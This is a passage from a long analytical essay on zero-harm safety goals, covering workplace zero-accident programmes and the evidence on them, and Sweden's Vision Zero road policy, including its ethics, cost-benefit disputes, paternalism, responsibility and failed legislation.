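The more serious charge is that zero goals make people less safe, and most of the evidence comes from workplaces. Robert Long, in a 2012 book about zero goals in industries such as mining and construction, argued that unachievable goals produce frustration and cynicism, and that zero language "primes workers for failure". Long relied on general psychology, some of which is now in doubt because many well-known priming experiments have failed to replicate. Sherratt (2014), in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry*, gives a more mixed picture, in which the programmes may inspire some people while others detach themselves from a goal they consider unattainable in a dangerous trade. One contractor's website promised that its programme, Beyond Zero, would do better than zero incidents, which is unlikely to have reduced the cynicism.

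Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and the best-known critic of zero harm, is more worried about hidden injuries. Suppose a worker gashes a hand on a site that has gone 200 days without a recorded injury. Reporting it would end the run, might bring blame and could cost the supervisor a bonus, so the worker bandages the hand and says nothing. Head office sees an excellent record and turns its attention to other sites, and nobody puts a guard on the blade that caused the injury.

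Some statistics fit this story. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that Finnish construction tended to have fewer deaths when it had more non-fatal accidents. Mendeloff and Burns (2013) found that American states with low rates of non-fatal construction injuries tended to have high construction death rates. Under-reporting would produce such a pattern, because an employer can leave a cut hand out of the records far more easily than a death. But neither study compared firms with and without zero goals, and the Finnish one appeared five years before Finland's network of zero-accident companies began.

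Sherratt and Dainty (2017) made that comparison in *UK construction safety*. They took 20 of the largest British contractors, sorted them by whether their websites showed a commitment to zero, and counted deaths and serious injuries from 2011–12 to 2014–15. The figures below come from Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020), a hostile review by a firm of accident investigators.

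| | Firms with a zero programme | Firms without one |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 9 | 11 |
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major or specified injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and such injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

Sherratt and Dainty called this a "zero paradox" and wrote that zero in practice meant a greater risk of injury or death, though they also urged caution. The data can't support that conclusion. If the two rates are rounded to whole numbers, the real gap could be anything from almost nothing to almost two. The rates also imply that the zero firms did about 58% of the work by turnover, so if both groups had been equally dangerous, all four deaths would still have occurred in the zero group about one time in nine. Turnover is also a poor stand-in for hours worked, since a firm fitting out expensive offices can earn more per worker than one pouring concrete.

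Neucom also objects that three of the four deaths, by its count, were at one contractor, Laing O'Rourke. The company's board had signed up to "Mission Zero", but Neucom argues that its sites had not put it into practice. Counting Laing O'Rourke as a firm without a zero target would leave one death among the zero firms and three among the rest. This is a fair complaint about judging firms by their websites, but it is also a dangerous argument. If we treat a death as proof that a company wasn't really pursuing zero, no number of deaths can count against the policy.

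Some of Neucom's own evidence supports Dekker. John Green of Laing O'Rourke told a trade magazine that the projects where people died had been "performing well on safety" and that deaths always come as a surprise. In one of the cases, workers had raised concerns on the shop floor while the safety record was good, and an inspector said the companies could easily have prevented the death if they had acted on earlier warnings.

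Success stories about aiming for zero have the same weakness. The builders of the venues for London's 2012 Olympics took a "zero tolerance" approach to unsafe conditions and worked about 80 million hours without a death. British construction averaged 38 deaths a year between 2010 and 2022, according to *Contemporary Safety Practices and Zero Fatalities Success Factors in the UK Construction* (2024), in a workforce of roughly two million. At that rate, 80 million hours of work would lead to fewer than one death on average, so an ordinary project that size would have had about an even chance of finishing without any.

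The largest study of zero-accident companies covered 27 firms in seven European countries, and Kines (2017) reports 8,819 questionnaires, two-thirds of them from workers. The researchers found strong commitment among managers and workers and regarded it as the main driver of long-term improvement. But the firms had all chosen the zero goal and agreed to be studied, and a questionnaire can't show how many injuries a firm would have had without the goal. The main sponsor named in Zwetsloot, Kines and colleagues (2015), *Success factors for the implementation of a Zero Accident Vision (ZAV)*, was the German accident insurers' association, which had made Vision Zero the basis of its prevention strategy in 2008.

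A later review, summarised by OSHwiki, lists what matters most in firms with a zero vision, including leadership, risk assessment and obeying safety law, all of which would help a firm with any goal. An aluminium smelter in New Zealand that adopted the slogan "Our Goal is Zero" in 1990 had become the safest of its class in the world by 2007. Young (2014) credits automation and better equipment design more than attempts to change workers' behaviour. In *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles*, Sherratt and Dainty want proof that safe workplaces with a zero goal are safe because of that goal and not in spite of it. Nobody has supplied that proof, and their own comparison doesn't prove the reverse.

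### Bonuses and blame

Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017) reply that the critics are describing misuse. The mistakes they list include treating zero as a target, holding people accountable for hitting it, perhaps with financial incentives, and concentrating on injury rates. They want companies to treat zero as a long process of improvement. Sherratt and Dainty ask why zero should not be the target if every accident is preventable. They add that an idea so easily misunderstood may not belong on a hoarding, and suggest calling it "Innovative Safety" instead.

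In a laboratory experiment by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), people made words from sets of letters and scored their own work. Those who missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their results than those who were only trying to do their best, whether or not money depended on the goal. The effect was particularly strong among people who had just fallen short. So removing the bonus would probably not remove all of the temptation to misreport, especially for a company whose only injury of the year came in December.

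Fear of punishment matters as well. The truck drivers in Latham and Baldes's study carried lighter loads in the second month, apparently to test management's promise that nobody would be punished for missing the goal. Management kept its promise, and the loads went back up.

Yet a company can punish people and still have fewer deaths if it punishes them for breaking vital safety rules, rather than for being hurt like Dekker's worker with the gashed hand. More than 350 people died working for Shell between 2000 and 2008. The company, which already had a "Goal Zero", then chose twelve existing rules that could easily get someone killed if broken, and made breaking them grounds for discipline, including dismissal. From 2008 to 2011 its rate of fatal incidents fell by 71%, compared with an average of 39% at other oil and gas companies. Some of that fall may be recovery from an unusually bad period,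 but concealment is unlikely to explain it because deaths are so hard to hide.

Road deaths are hard to hide too, and the police and hospitals who record them aren't responsible for road design. Dekker's objection therefore applies less to Vision Zero's goal of no deaths than to a building firm's zero target. It applies more to the goal of no serious injuries, because someone has to judge whether an injury is serious and lasting. A road authority that tied its regional directors' pay to that count would give them the same reason to undercount injuries that the site supervisor has.

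## The ethical case for zero and the dispute with cost-benefit analysis

Supporters of Vision Zero defend it more because they think any other goal would be morally wrong than as a way of making people work harder. Tingvall and Haworth write that deaths and serious injuries on the roads can "never be ethically acceptable". They add that designers of the road system may never exchange life and health for other benefits to society, and that after every death or serious injury they must act to prevent a similar one.

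Almost everyone agrees that road deaths are bad, but critics of Vision Zero dispute that a country does wrong by accepting some in return for quicker journeys or lower taxes.

### How strict the rule is

On a strong reading of the rule, the authority must take any measure that would save a life, no matter how much money, time, freedom or anything else people have to give up. The philosopher Jonathan Glover called this the "no trade-off view" and pointed out that anyone who holds it must prefer one piece of life-saving equipment to any amount of better housing or schooling. Elvebakk (2005), in *Ethics and road safety policy*, applies Glover's label to Vision Zero.

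On a weak reading of Vision Zero, the authority may leave a road dangerous if it can't afford to rebuild it, but it must regard this as a failing that it still has to put right.

Critics have plenty of evidence for the strong reading. Tingvall and Haworth rank safety above every other concern in road transport except environmental harm to health. Bany (2013), in *Philosophical Considerations on Vision Zero*, finds an "all-or-nothing attitude" in the policy and quotes Tingvall as saying that 96% seat belt use isn't good enough and that in the long run "motorcycles must go".

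But Tingvall and Haworth's practical advice is much less strict. They want authorities to gradually match speeds to the safety of each road. If a government finds much lower speeds unacceptable, they advise it to invest in better roads instead. They also think it may be unrealistic to build a road that is safe for people who don't wear seat belts. Someone who put safety above everything else would lower the speed limit until those people were safe too.

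Tingvall had already attached a condition to the rule in 1997. If a new road, car design or regulation could save lives, society must always take the opportunity, "provided that no other more cost-effective action would produce the same safety benefit". In principle, cost would then affect only the choice of how to save lives. But in practice, a road authority can nearly always find a cheaper way to save as many lives on some other road, so it can keep postponing an expensive measure until the cheaper ones run out.

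Hansson and two co-authors openly adopt the weak reading in their review of the objections for The Vision Zero Handbook, and point out that the strong reading would require all traffic to stop immediately. Their review is the fullest available, but they sympathise with the policy. Still, the older texts mostly support them on this point. In practice, the defenders hold the weak reading, even if some of them still use the language of the strong one.

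### Whether safer roads could cost lives elsewhere

In 1999 the Norwegian road safety researcher Rune Elvik argued in *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* that eliminating road deaths might increase the total number of deaths. People with higher incomes live longer on average, as several analyses of Norwegian data showed. If this is partly because money buys better health, a policy that makes a country poorer will kill some people, although nobody will be able to identify them. A sufficiently expensive safety programme could therefore cause more deaths than it prevents.

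Elvik estimated from Norwegian data that one more person dies for every NOK 25 million to NOK 317 million of income that the country loses. Elvik then drew up a hypothetical Vision Zero programme that would cut Norway's road deaths from about 300 a year to about 90. At the lowest estimate, NOK 25 million per death, the income lost to the programme would cause about 1,355 deaths a year. The programme would prevent 210 road deaths a year, so Norway would have about 1,145 more deaths a year overall.

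The result depends heavily on using the lowest estimate in Elvik's range, one death for every NOK 25 million of lost income. At that rate, the programme would have to reduce income by about NOK 34 billion a year to cause 1,355 deaths. Dividing the same sum by the higher values in the range gives far fewer deaths.

| Income loss that causes one death | Deaths caused per year | Road deaths prevented per year | Change in total deaths |
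|---|---|---|---|
| NOK 25 million | 1,355 | 210 | 1,145 more |
| NOK 161 million | 210 | 210 | None |
| NOK 317 million | 107 | 210 | 103 fewer |

Elvik also acknowledged that no study of income and mortality fully meets the usual tests of causation, though the evidence on balance seemed to favour a causal link. Sick people tend to earn less, so poor health explains some of the link between low income and mortality. Elvik concluded only that nobody could rule out a rise in total mortality, and that this left the policy's advocates with a moral dilemma. Elvebakk, writing for a research project that Elvik managed, later cited the paper as showing that higher mortality was probable, which is more than Elvik had claimed.

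Elvik also made a stranger argument. If the real principle behind Vision Zero is to minimise deaths, then as long as patients are dying for lack of organs, the state should draw healthy people by lot and kill them for transplants, since one donor could save several patients. This argument works against anyone who cares only about the total number of deaths. But people can want to prevent deaths without thinking that the state may kill to do so, and nothing in Vision Zero suggests that it may.

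Hansson and co-authors reject the charge that Vision Zero crowds out other social goals. They call it a straw man because it assumes that road safety always comes first. They also point out that hardly anyone complains about the very high safety demands on airlines or tries to evaluate them systematically with cost-benefit analysis.

The reply rebuts the claim that Vision Zero commits a country to Elvik's programme, since a government can aim at zero and still decline to make itself NOK 34 billion poorer every year. But the reply doesn't help a finance minister decide how much to spend on roads this year and how much on hospitals. Hansson and co-authors more or less concede this when they say that supporters seldom make clear how the goal relates to other goals. The rule against exchanging life for other benefits doesn't help either, because Elvik was comparing lives with lives.

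The part of Elvik's objection that still holds does not depend on statistics about income. If a government spends NOK 160 million on preventing one road death when the same money would have saved five people if spent on ambulances, four more people die. In a 2008 passage that Bany quotes, Andersson and Pettersson asked why preventing road deaths should take priority over preventing deaths from other causes, and thought that the policy largely lacked an explanation.

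One possible explanation is that the state builds the roads and sets the speed limits, so it is more responsible for road deaths than for drownings in a lake. That could justify spending somewhat more per life on roads, but not an unlimited amount. The objection is also weaker against some measures than others. A lower speed limit mostly makes drivers' trips longer, and a hospital couldn't have used those minutes to treat patients.

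### A barrier that fails the test

Sweden adopted Vision Zero without giving up cost-benefit analysis. According to Trafikanalys' *Uppföljning av de transportpolitiska målen 2026* (2026), economic efficiency is still part of the overall goal of Swedish transport policy, alongside the road safety targets. Trafikverket's *ASEK 8.0* (2024) sets out the methods and values that the agency's analysts must use. According to Riksdagen's *Samhällsekonomiska analyser för planering av väg- och järnvägsinvesteringar* (2026), a group from the Riksdag's transport committee began reviewing the agency's analyses in January 2026, partly because critics had accused the agency of putting roads at a disadvantage.

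The value of preventing a death rose from SEK 4.2 million in 1985 to SEK 7.2 million in 1990 and SEK 46.4 million in 2024, without adjusting for inflation (Persson 2025, *Skadeprevention och ekonomi inom vägtrafiken*). The largest recent increase came in 2018, when the Swedish Transport Administration raised the figure from SEK 24 million to SEK 40.5 million (The Local 2018, *Sweden’s traffic regulator increases 'value' of road safety*). The agency revised its guidelines again in 2026, but *ASEK 8.1* (Broberg 2026) lists no change to the values for accidents.

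Many safety measures cost far less than this per life saved. Persson lists some costs from a 1991 study, in which the researchers counted each injury as a fraction of a death.

| Measure | Cost per death prevented, SEK million (1990 prices) |
|---|---|
| Tunnels and bridges for pedestrians and cyclists | 0.4 |
| Concrete barrier between opposing lanes | 1.8 |
| Clearing snow and ice from foot and cycle paths | 4.3 |
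| Mini-roundabout | 5.9 |
| Upgrading an expressway to a motorway | 11.7 |
| Traffic signals in towns | 23.8 |

At the 1990 value of SEK 7.2 million, four of these measures pass the test and two fail. For the cost of saving one life with traffic signals, Sweden could have saved about sixty with tunnels and bridges, at least until it ran out of good places to build them. Both sides of the dispute can agree that the tunnels and bridges should come first, because that ranking doesn't require putting a price on life.

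Barriers between lanes also generally look like good value, but this depends heavily on how many people use the road and on the official value of a life. The barrier on the 21-kilometre road described earlier would cost SEK 120 million and prevent six deaths in forty years. It failed the cost-benefit test when preventing a death was valued at SEK 12.9 million. At SEK 46.4 million per death prevented, the benefit is SEK 278 million, so the barrier passes easily if its cost has stayed the same.

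Now take a quieter road of the same length, also with a 90 km/h limit, where 500 cars travel each day with one person in each. Engineers expect two people to die there in head-on crashes over the next sixty years. A barrier would again cost SEK 120 million and prevent both deaths. Lowering the limit to 70 km/h would prevent one death and add four minutes to each trip. These numbers are invented, but the values of a life and of travel time are those Persson gives for 2024.

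Trafikverket's *Användningsområden och effektmodeller EVA 2026.1* describes the agency's model for road projects, which multiplies the number of deaths avoided by the value of a death and usually adds up the benefits over sixty years. The model also discounts later benefits and raises the value of a death over time. The calculations here leave out injuries and assume that these two adjustments cancel out.

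Preventing two deaths, valued at SEK 46.4 million each, gives the barrier a benefit of SEK 92.8 million, which is SEK 27.2 million less than its cost. Under the model, a project is profitable if its net benefit divided by its cost is above zero. For the barrier, the result is about −0.23.

Under the lower limit, drivers would spend an extra 730,000 hours on the road over 10.95 million trips in sixty years. At SEK 139 an hour, that time is worth about SEK 101 million, more than the SEK 46.4 million assigned to the one death prevented, so the lower limit also fails the cost-benefit test.

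An analyst who follows these results leaves the quiet road as it is. The SEK 120 million can go to the busier road, where the same barrier would prevent nine deaths in sixty years, or to a non-safety project if it has a better return. The analyst has no reason to reconsider the quiet road unless traffic, costs or the official values change.

A planner who takes the strong reading literally has to build the barrier. Under Tingvall's condition, the authority could refuse only if something cheaper worked just as well, and the lower speed limit saves one person instead of two. The money would be better spent on the busier road, but a barrier there would not save the two people who will die here. The authority would also have to build barriers on all the other quiet roads at once, which no budget would cover.

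A planner who takes the weak reading will spend the first SEK 120 million on the busier road, just as the analyst does. The planner then lowers the limit on the quiet road to 70 km/h and keeps the barrier on the list of future work. Engineers know they have to cut the barrier's cost from SEK 5.7 million to SEK 4.4 million a kilometre to satisfy the analyst too.

As on the busier road, the barrier looks worthwhile if the speed limit is lowered first, with benefits of about SEK 148 million, but the two steps together still lose SEK 27 million.

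The two approaches therefore treat the busy road the same and differ over the quiet one. Elvebakk notes that spending money where it prevents the most deaths leaves people on quiet roads at higher risk than everyone else. The difference between the approaches would grow if Sweden ran out of busy roads without barriers. The analyst would stop spending at SEK 46.4 million per life, while the Vision Zero planner has no such limit and would ask for a larger budget. If the government refused, the "temporary" compromise on the quiet road could easily last the full sixty years.

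Supporters often try to avoid this conflict by describing safety as an investment. Speakers at a Swedish research day in June 2026 suggested that the real question might be whether Sweden could afford not to reach Vision Zero, according to SAFER's *What counts?* (2026). That is a good argument for the foot tunnels and the busy road, which the analyst already supports. It doesn't work for the quiet road, where the barrier costs more than its benefits are worth at the official values, so the case for building it has to be ethical.

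### Four minutes each against one life

Cost-benefit analysts also have an ethical case. Someone who commutes both ways on the quiet road 220 days a year would lose 29 hours a year to the lower limit, and their yearly risk of dying would fall by about one in 25,000. Many people would refuse that trade, and the official value of a life is meant to reflect such preferences. The analyst can therefore say that the authority respects people's wishes by not lowering the limit.

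On this view, each driver gets the four minutes and runs the risk, and nobody knows in advance who will be in the crash, so nobody is sacrificing one person for the convenience of others.

This argument is strong when the people who save the time are also the ones in danger. It is much weaker for a child who walks to school along the road and bears a risk without saving any of the four minutes. Elvebakk, although a critic of Vision Zero, points out that some people in traffic have far worse odds than others, and that pedestrians and cyclists run high risks while posing little danger to anyone else. Elvebakk thinks they may have a stronger claim to protection. The rule against exchanging life for other benefits is most convincing in their case, because one person would die so that others could arrive earlier.

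### Risks that people accept

Elvebakk's main ethical objection is that a large number of deaths doesn't by itself show that anyone has acted wrongly. In 2003, 502 people in Norway killed themselves and 280 died in traffic, but few would conclude from the number of suicides alone that Norwegian policy was unethical. People also die every year while skiing, fishing and swimming. Hardly anyone calls for regulation, because people accept the risk as part of the activity.

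Richard Allsop made a similar case in 2005. People use the roads to meet others, get what they need and live a full life, and Allsop saw nothing unacceptable in principle about some risk of death in return. "Safety is for living," Allsop wrote. Allsop later compared the risk of death per hour on the roads with the risk in the rest of everyday life. Elvebakk reports that travelling is four to ten times as risky as other activities, counting both deaths and severe injuries.

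Hansson and co-authors reply that most people who die on the roads never wanted to take a risk. They had to travel, and the dangerous road system was the only one available. Even people who seek out danger usually want something else that comes with it. A bungee jumper, for example, wants the thrill and would choose a safer cord if the jump were otherwise the same.

The bungee example is of limited help because the safer cord has no drawbacks for the jumper. If it cost ten times as much or made the jump half as long, some jumpers would keep the old one. Real safety measures usually take money or time, and the commuter who would rather have 29 hours a year than a slightly lower risk is making that trade. So Hansson and co-authors show that people don't want the risk for its own sake, but not that they would accept any sacrifice to be rid of it.

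Their point about having no alternative is better. Someone who lives twenty kilometres from work with no bus has not accepted the risk of a missing barrier in the way that a skier accepts the risk of the mountain. In *Zero deaths*, a reply to Allsop, Semlyen (2016) adds that even chosen risks come with safeguards. An acrobatics class usually has a qualified teacher, and somebody investigates if there is an accident.

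Elvebakk also criticizes the comparison with flying that Tingvall's group favored. Airlines and railways are closed, professional systems, whereas almost anyone can use a road for almost any purpose. Norway's motorcycle union had made the same point in 1997. Elvebakk argues that comparing driving with flying rather than skiing is a political choice to treat driving as a more regulated activity, and that the ethical arguments follow from that choice.

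Elvebakk is right that the comparison can't prove that roads ought to be as safe as planes. But the fact that most drivers are amateurs mainly affects how difficult and expensive it is to make roads safe. A passenger who dies in a friend's car had no more control over the crash than a passenger in a plane, and the death matters as much. That leaves Allsop's more modest claim that it can be reasonable to accept some risk for the sake of other things in life. This claim contradicts the strong reading but is compatible with the weak one, as long as nobody uses it as a reason to stop making roads safer.

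### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means restricting people's freedom for their own good. The Swedish critic Ekelund complained in 1999 that it is paternalistic, or even dictatorial, to force people to be more cautious than they want to be. Bany makes the charge more precise by using the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between hard and soft paternalism. Hard paternalists would protect competent adults even from fully voluntary choices, while soft paternalists would step in only when a choice isn't voluntary, or for long enough to find out.

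In 2015 Elvebakk extended the complaint to technology. An alcohol interlock tests the driver's breath and keeps the car from starting if it detects too much alcohol. A driver can still break a ban on drunk driving and risk punishment, but the interlock takes the decision away. Elvebakk thought this was significantly more paternalistic when the purpose was to protect the driver.

Hansson and co-authors answer that stopping drunk drivers and speeding drivers isn't paternalistic, because they endanger other people. They cite American figures from 1997 showing that about a quarter of traffic deaths among children under 15 involved alcohol. When a child passenger died in a crash involving a drunk driver, the child was in the drunk driver's car nearly two-thirds of the time. Their answer is convincing for interlocks and speed limits. Elvebakk had accepted much of it in 2005, noting that even a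 strict liberal might restrict driving because of the danger to others.

The barrier on the quiet road isn't paternalistic either. Hardly anyone drifts into the oncoming lane on purpose, and stopping the car protects the people coming the other way. Much of Vision Zero likewise changes what happens after a mistake without restricting people's choices.

But Hansson and co-authors go too far when they reject the charge of paternalism outright. Tingvall and Haworth list seat belt interlocks first among their improvements to cars, and a seat belt mainly protects the person who wears it. That protection is the main reason for wanting everyone to buckle up, though an unbelted passenger can also injure others in the car and taxpayers may have to cover the hospital bill. Sweden and Norway made seat belts compulsory before they adopted Vision Zero, so the policy didn't introduce paternalism to the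 roads. It does give authorities a reason to go further, because an unbelted driver's death counts against the goal of zero like any other.

Motorcycles are the hardest case for Vision Zero. A careful, sober rider runs a much higher risk than a car driver and poses less danger to other people. If Tingvall is right that motorcycling can never be safe enough, reaching zero means ending something that many adults enjoy and whose dangers they know. The critics have a good point here, because the danger riders pose to others isn't enough to justify that. Supporters would have to defend some hard paternalism or let people knowingly take risks that endanger only themselves.

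Elvebakk suggests that it may matter more to protect people who have no choice about the danger, such as children playing near their homes. A government could write that priority into the goal by no longer counting deaths from freely chosen risks. Officials would then have to decide which of the dead had chosen the risk. A motorcyclist who dies after misjudging a bend, for example, may have chosen to ride but did not choose the mistake.

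## Who is responsible for a road death

Swedish law had a simple answer when a motorcyclist died after misjudging a bend: the rider should have taken more care. The Riksdag did not abolish that duty when it adopted Vision Zero, and the Traffic Ordinance of 1998 repeated it. But the policy placed the duty within a wider division of responsibility, which Tingvall and Haworth give as three rules:

1. The designers of the road system always have the ultimate responsibility for its design, operation and use, and therefore for how safe the whole system is.
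2. Road users are responsible for following the rules that the designers set.
3. If users don't follow the rules because they don't know them, don't accept them or aren't able to, or if people get hurt, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

The third rule covers people who refuse to obey as well as those who make honest mistakes, so designers can't escape responsibility by showing that the driver knowingly broke the law. The Swedish government described a chain of responsibility that begins and ends with the designers, and the World Road Association (PIARC) has adopted this description in *Safe System*, part of its safety manual.

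The government counted road authorities, carmakers and transport operators as designers, along with the bodies responsible for supporting work such as regulation, driver education, rescue and rehabilitation. Belin and Tillgren observe in *Vision Zero. How a Policy Innovation is Dashed by Interest Conflicts* that this leaves out hardly anyone except individual road users. For example, a taxi company is a designer, but a taxi driver on the road is a user. The broad definition makes sense for prevention, since driving schools and hospitals can also save lives, but it caused problems when inquiries tried to turn the principle into law.

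### Blame and the duty to prevent

Nihlén Fahlquist (2006), in *Responsibility ascriptions and Vision Zero*, distinguishes two senses of responsibility. Backward-looking responsibility concerns harm that has already happened and includes blame. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring about a better result in future. It includes only potential blame, because we are likely to blame people with this duty if they don't achieve what we expect.

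Under Vision Zero, individuals keep their backward-looking responsibility and some of the forward-looking kind. The policy adds an explicit forward-looking responsibility for the designers.

Suppose a drunk driver crosses the centre line of a 90 km/h road that has no barrier and kills a woman in an oncoming car.

| | Blame for this death | Duty to prevent the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk driver | Yes, and a court can convict | Never drive drunk again |
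| Road authority | Only if it had neglected an earlier duty | Separate the lanes or lower the speed limit |
| Carmaker | Only if it had neglected an earlier duty | Build cars that a drunk person can't start |
| Police | Only if they had neglected an earlier duty | Test more drivers on such roads |

If the driver had been sober and had a stroke, nobody would blame them, but the woman would still be dead and the road authority would have the same reason to separate the lanes. Convicting the drunk driver may keep them off the road for a while, but it does not protect anyone from the next driver who drifts across the line.

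The authority's duty doesn't make the drunk driver any less guilty. If a bank leaves its vault open overnight, we can blame the manager without excusing the thief, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves.

Suppose a second head-on crash kills someone on the same road a year later. The authority knew about the danger, so it has to explain what it did in the meantime. If it did nothing, it has failed in its forward-looking duty and deserves some blame for the second death. If it spent its barrier money on a busier road, where the same sum would save more lives, it has a decent answer, but it would still have to explain why it didn't lower the speed limit.

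Tingvall and Haworth's rule that designers must take "necessary steps" after every death or serious injury doesn't settle such cases, because it sets no deadline or limit on cost. So the death alone doesn't show that the authority failed. We also need to know what it could have done and what it did.

### Why the 95% figure does not settle where to act

A crash usually has several contributing factors, and removing any one of them might have prevented the death. The claim that human error causes about 95% of crashes is therefore not enough reason to concentrate on drivers.

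In an invented example, a driver's error contributed to 95 of 100 fatal head-on crashes on roads without a barrier, and the missing barrier contributed to all 100. The two figures add up to 195% because 95 of the crashes are counted in both. Neither figure shows which factor is easier to change. A campaign that prevented one error in ten would prevent nine or ten of these crashes, while barriers that stopped nine cars in ten would prevent 90. To decide what to do, an authority needs estimates of how many crashes each measure would prevent, along with the costs.

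Roger Johansson, one of the policy's creators, wrote in 2009 that 95% of crashes depend on human error but 95% of the solutions lie in changing roads, streets or vehicles. The second figure is a slogan rather than a count. Tingvall and Haworth themselves thought that measures against speeding and drunk driving had done most to reduce deaths and injuries in the Australian state of Victoria in the early 1990s. Changing drivers' behaviour can therefore be the best choice, and it can be part of the designers' job, since Sweden counts the police as designers.

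Two British psychologists, Howarth and Repetto-Wright, described in 1978 how officials explained crashes that injured child pedestrians. The police most often wrote that the child "ran heedlessly into the road". Courts tended to find that the driver could not have prevented the crash, and safety experts recommended training the children. But when the psychologists watched children cross roads, the children were alert to the traffic and often frightened of it. They sometimes misjudged a car's speed, or watched one car so closely that they missed another. In the moments before a crash, the driver could usually see the child, and misjudged what the child would do.

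Howarth and Repetto-Wright concluded that drivers were at least equally responsible, because they had the most power to prevent these crashes. They rejected a policy of relying on bridges and underpasses because they thought it would cost too much and would imply that nobody was to blame. The second reason confuses blame with prevention, since a town can build an underpass and still prosecute a reckless driver.

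*Road Safety in the Context of Urban Development in Sweden and California* (McAndrews, 2010) traces the American version of this habit to the early twentieth century, when experts borrowed the idea of the "accident-prone" person from workplace safety and reformers blamed immigrants, racial minorities and the poor for disorder on the roads. The paper argues that the familiar figure, which McAndrews gives as 90%, makes road safety look like a private problem and hides the choices of designers and policymakers. For example, the US Federal Highway Administration budgeted more than $9 billion a year for road safety and $23 billion for reducing congestion, a choice that drivers didn't make but that shaped the roads they used.

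McAndrews also found that professionals in Sweden and California had similar ideas about how drivers, roads and vehicles produce danger. The main differences were in their institutions, such as how closely these coordinated transport with land use. So engineers who are persuaded that road design matters probably also need the power and money to change it.

Lie and Tingvall (2024), in *Are crash causation studies the best way to understand system failures*, recommend that people stop using the term "causation" because it directs action only toward the road user. This seems to go too far. Anyone who says that a barrier would have saved the woman in the oncoming car is making a claim about causes, and an engineer should have evidence for it before spending SEK 120 million. Their criticism of the search for a single cause is more convincing.

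### Four inquiries into a legal duty

When the government proposed Vision Zero in 1997, it promised an inquiry to specify what the designers' responsibility meant. It appointed the inquiry in July 1999, after a scandal over a crash that killed two men. In 1998 Brittmarie Utterström, head of the National Society for Road Safety, had accused the Road Administration of causing their deaths, and a journalist at the newspaper *Expressen* followed with a series of highly critical articles. The government responded with an eleven-point programme that included the inquiry. The programme also announced an evaluation of the society's work and its use of government money, which Belin and Tillgren interpret as a warning to the society not to criticise its funder.

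The inquiry reported in April 2000 that Sweden had many traffic laws but that designers' responsibility for preventing injuries was, in principle, unregulated. Railways, aviation and workplaces had much more developed rules. According to Belin's *At national level*, the inquiry wanted designers to study fatal crashes and propose improvements. It also wanted a new inspectorate to evaluate the road system, make sure that crash investigations were adequate and write rules on quality assurance.

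Three more inquiries followed, and then a proposal from a new government agency.

| Year | Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | A law on the responsibility of all system designers | The government pursued only the inspectorate |
| 2002 | An inspectorate, and a clearer legal duty for designers | The inspectorate opened in 2003, but no law followed |
| 2006 | A general safety requirement for public roads, as a first step toward covering other designers | No law |
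| 2008 | A duty for all road authorities, including municipalities | No law |
| 2009 | A duty for all state, municipal and private road authorities, as part of adopting an EU directive | A 2010 act covering only the main European routes |

The third inquiry began only because the Riksdag forced the government to examine a single inspectorate for all kinds of transport. It found that individual road users still bore almost all the responsibility, nine years after politicians had said this should change.

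In November 2008 the European Union adopted a directive on managing road safety, which Sweden had opposed. It applied to the trans-European network, the main long-distance routes between member countries. The network made up about 20% of Sweden's national roads but carried 62% of the traffic. The new Transport Agency proposed using the opportunity to place a duty on everyone who ran a road, and most of those who commented on the scope of the law wanted it to go beyond what the directive required.

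The Road Administration, the largest road manager in the country, replied that the cost estimates were too vague to justify going further. The government agreed. It said a wider law might impose excessive costs on road authorities, and it didn't want to add to the burden of regulation. It promised to watch how the narrower law worked and get a better idea of the costs. The Road Safety Act of 2010 therefore applied only to the trans-European network, where the road authority "shall systematically and continuously take the measures necessary to prevent serious injuries". The Act would not normally cover a quiet rural road that fails the cost-benefit test.

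The agency where Tingvall had developed Vision Zero helped to limit the legal duty that would have enforced it. Belin and Tillgren explain the outcome with a theory from the American political scientist James Q. Wilson. If a law benefits many people slightly and places its costs on a few organisations, those organisations have strong reasons to resist it, and the beneficiaries are too scattered to oppose them. The Swedish inquiries had narrowed the duty from all designers to road authorities because lawyers could define a road authority more easily, but this concentrated the costs on a small, well-organised group.

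The theory fits, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. Belin and Tillgren worked mainly from official documents, and the most specific objection they report is the Road Administration's complaint that the estimates were vague, which may well have been true. They also mention that it was hard to say who the designers were, and that national and international law had long placed the duty on road users. They admit that the government may simply have believed that other methods worked well enough. Belin worked for the Road Administration's successor, so the account is well informed but not independent.

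### What Sweden used in place of a law

The Road Traffic Inspectorate operated from 2003 to the end of 2008. It was supposed to analyse the road system and persuade authorities, municipalities and others to prevent serious crashes systematically. No law backed its work, and it was a unit of the Road Administration, one of the organisations it most needed to criticise. It still accused the Road Administration of lacking a safety culture. The inspectorate ceased to exist when the government created the Transport Agency in January 2009.

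The government also used its own purchases to promote road safety. From February 2009, an ordinance allowed state agencies to buy only cars and car travel that met high environmental and safety standards, and required as many of the cars as possible to have alcohol interlocks. The ordinance covered safety partly because the government was already writing environmental rules for the same purchases.

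Tingvall and Haworth had recommended something similar in 1999. They wanted large fleet buyers, starting with state and local governments, to form an alliance and gradually demand safer cars. They thought demand should come before regulation in the short run, so the voluntary approach was part of the original plan as well as a substitute for the missing law. The Swedish Transport Administration's *Vision Zero and ways to work* still describes market demand as a way of governing development and credits it with good results for cars.

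Belin and Tillgren count twelve government initiatives between 1997 and 2009 that relied on information, evaluation or cooperation. In one, known by the Swedish acronym OLA, designers meet to review the facts about a safety problem, discuss solutions and state what each of them will do. The government also supported Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings, and greatly increased spending on safety measures for national roads. Belin and Tillgren did not examine how well any of this worked.

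Hysing (2021), in *Responsibilization*, finds that Swedish policy did shift responsibility from individual road users to a broad set of designers, and that the state used "soft governance measures" to get private organisations to accept it. The law has changed less. The EU extended its directive in 2019 to motorways and other primary roads outside the trans-European network, but five years later Lie and Tingvall were still discussing why the preventive approach was neither law nor generally accepted in Sweden.

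### Designers who answer to nobody

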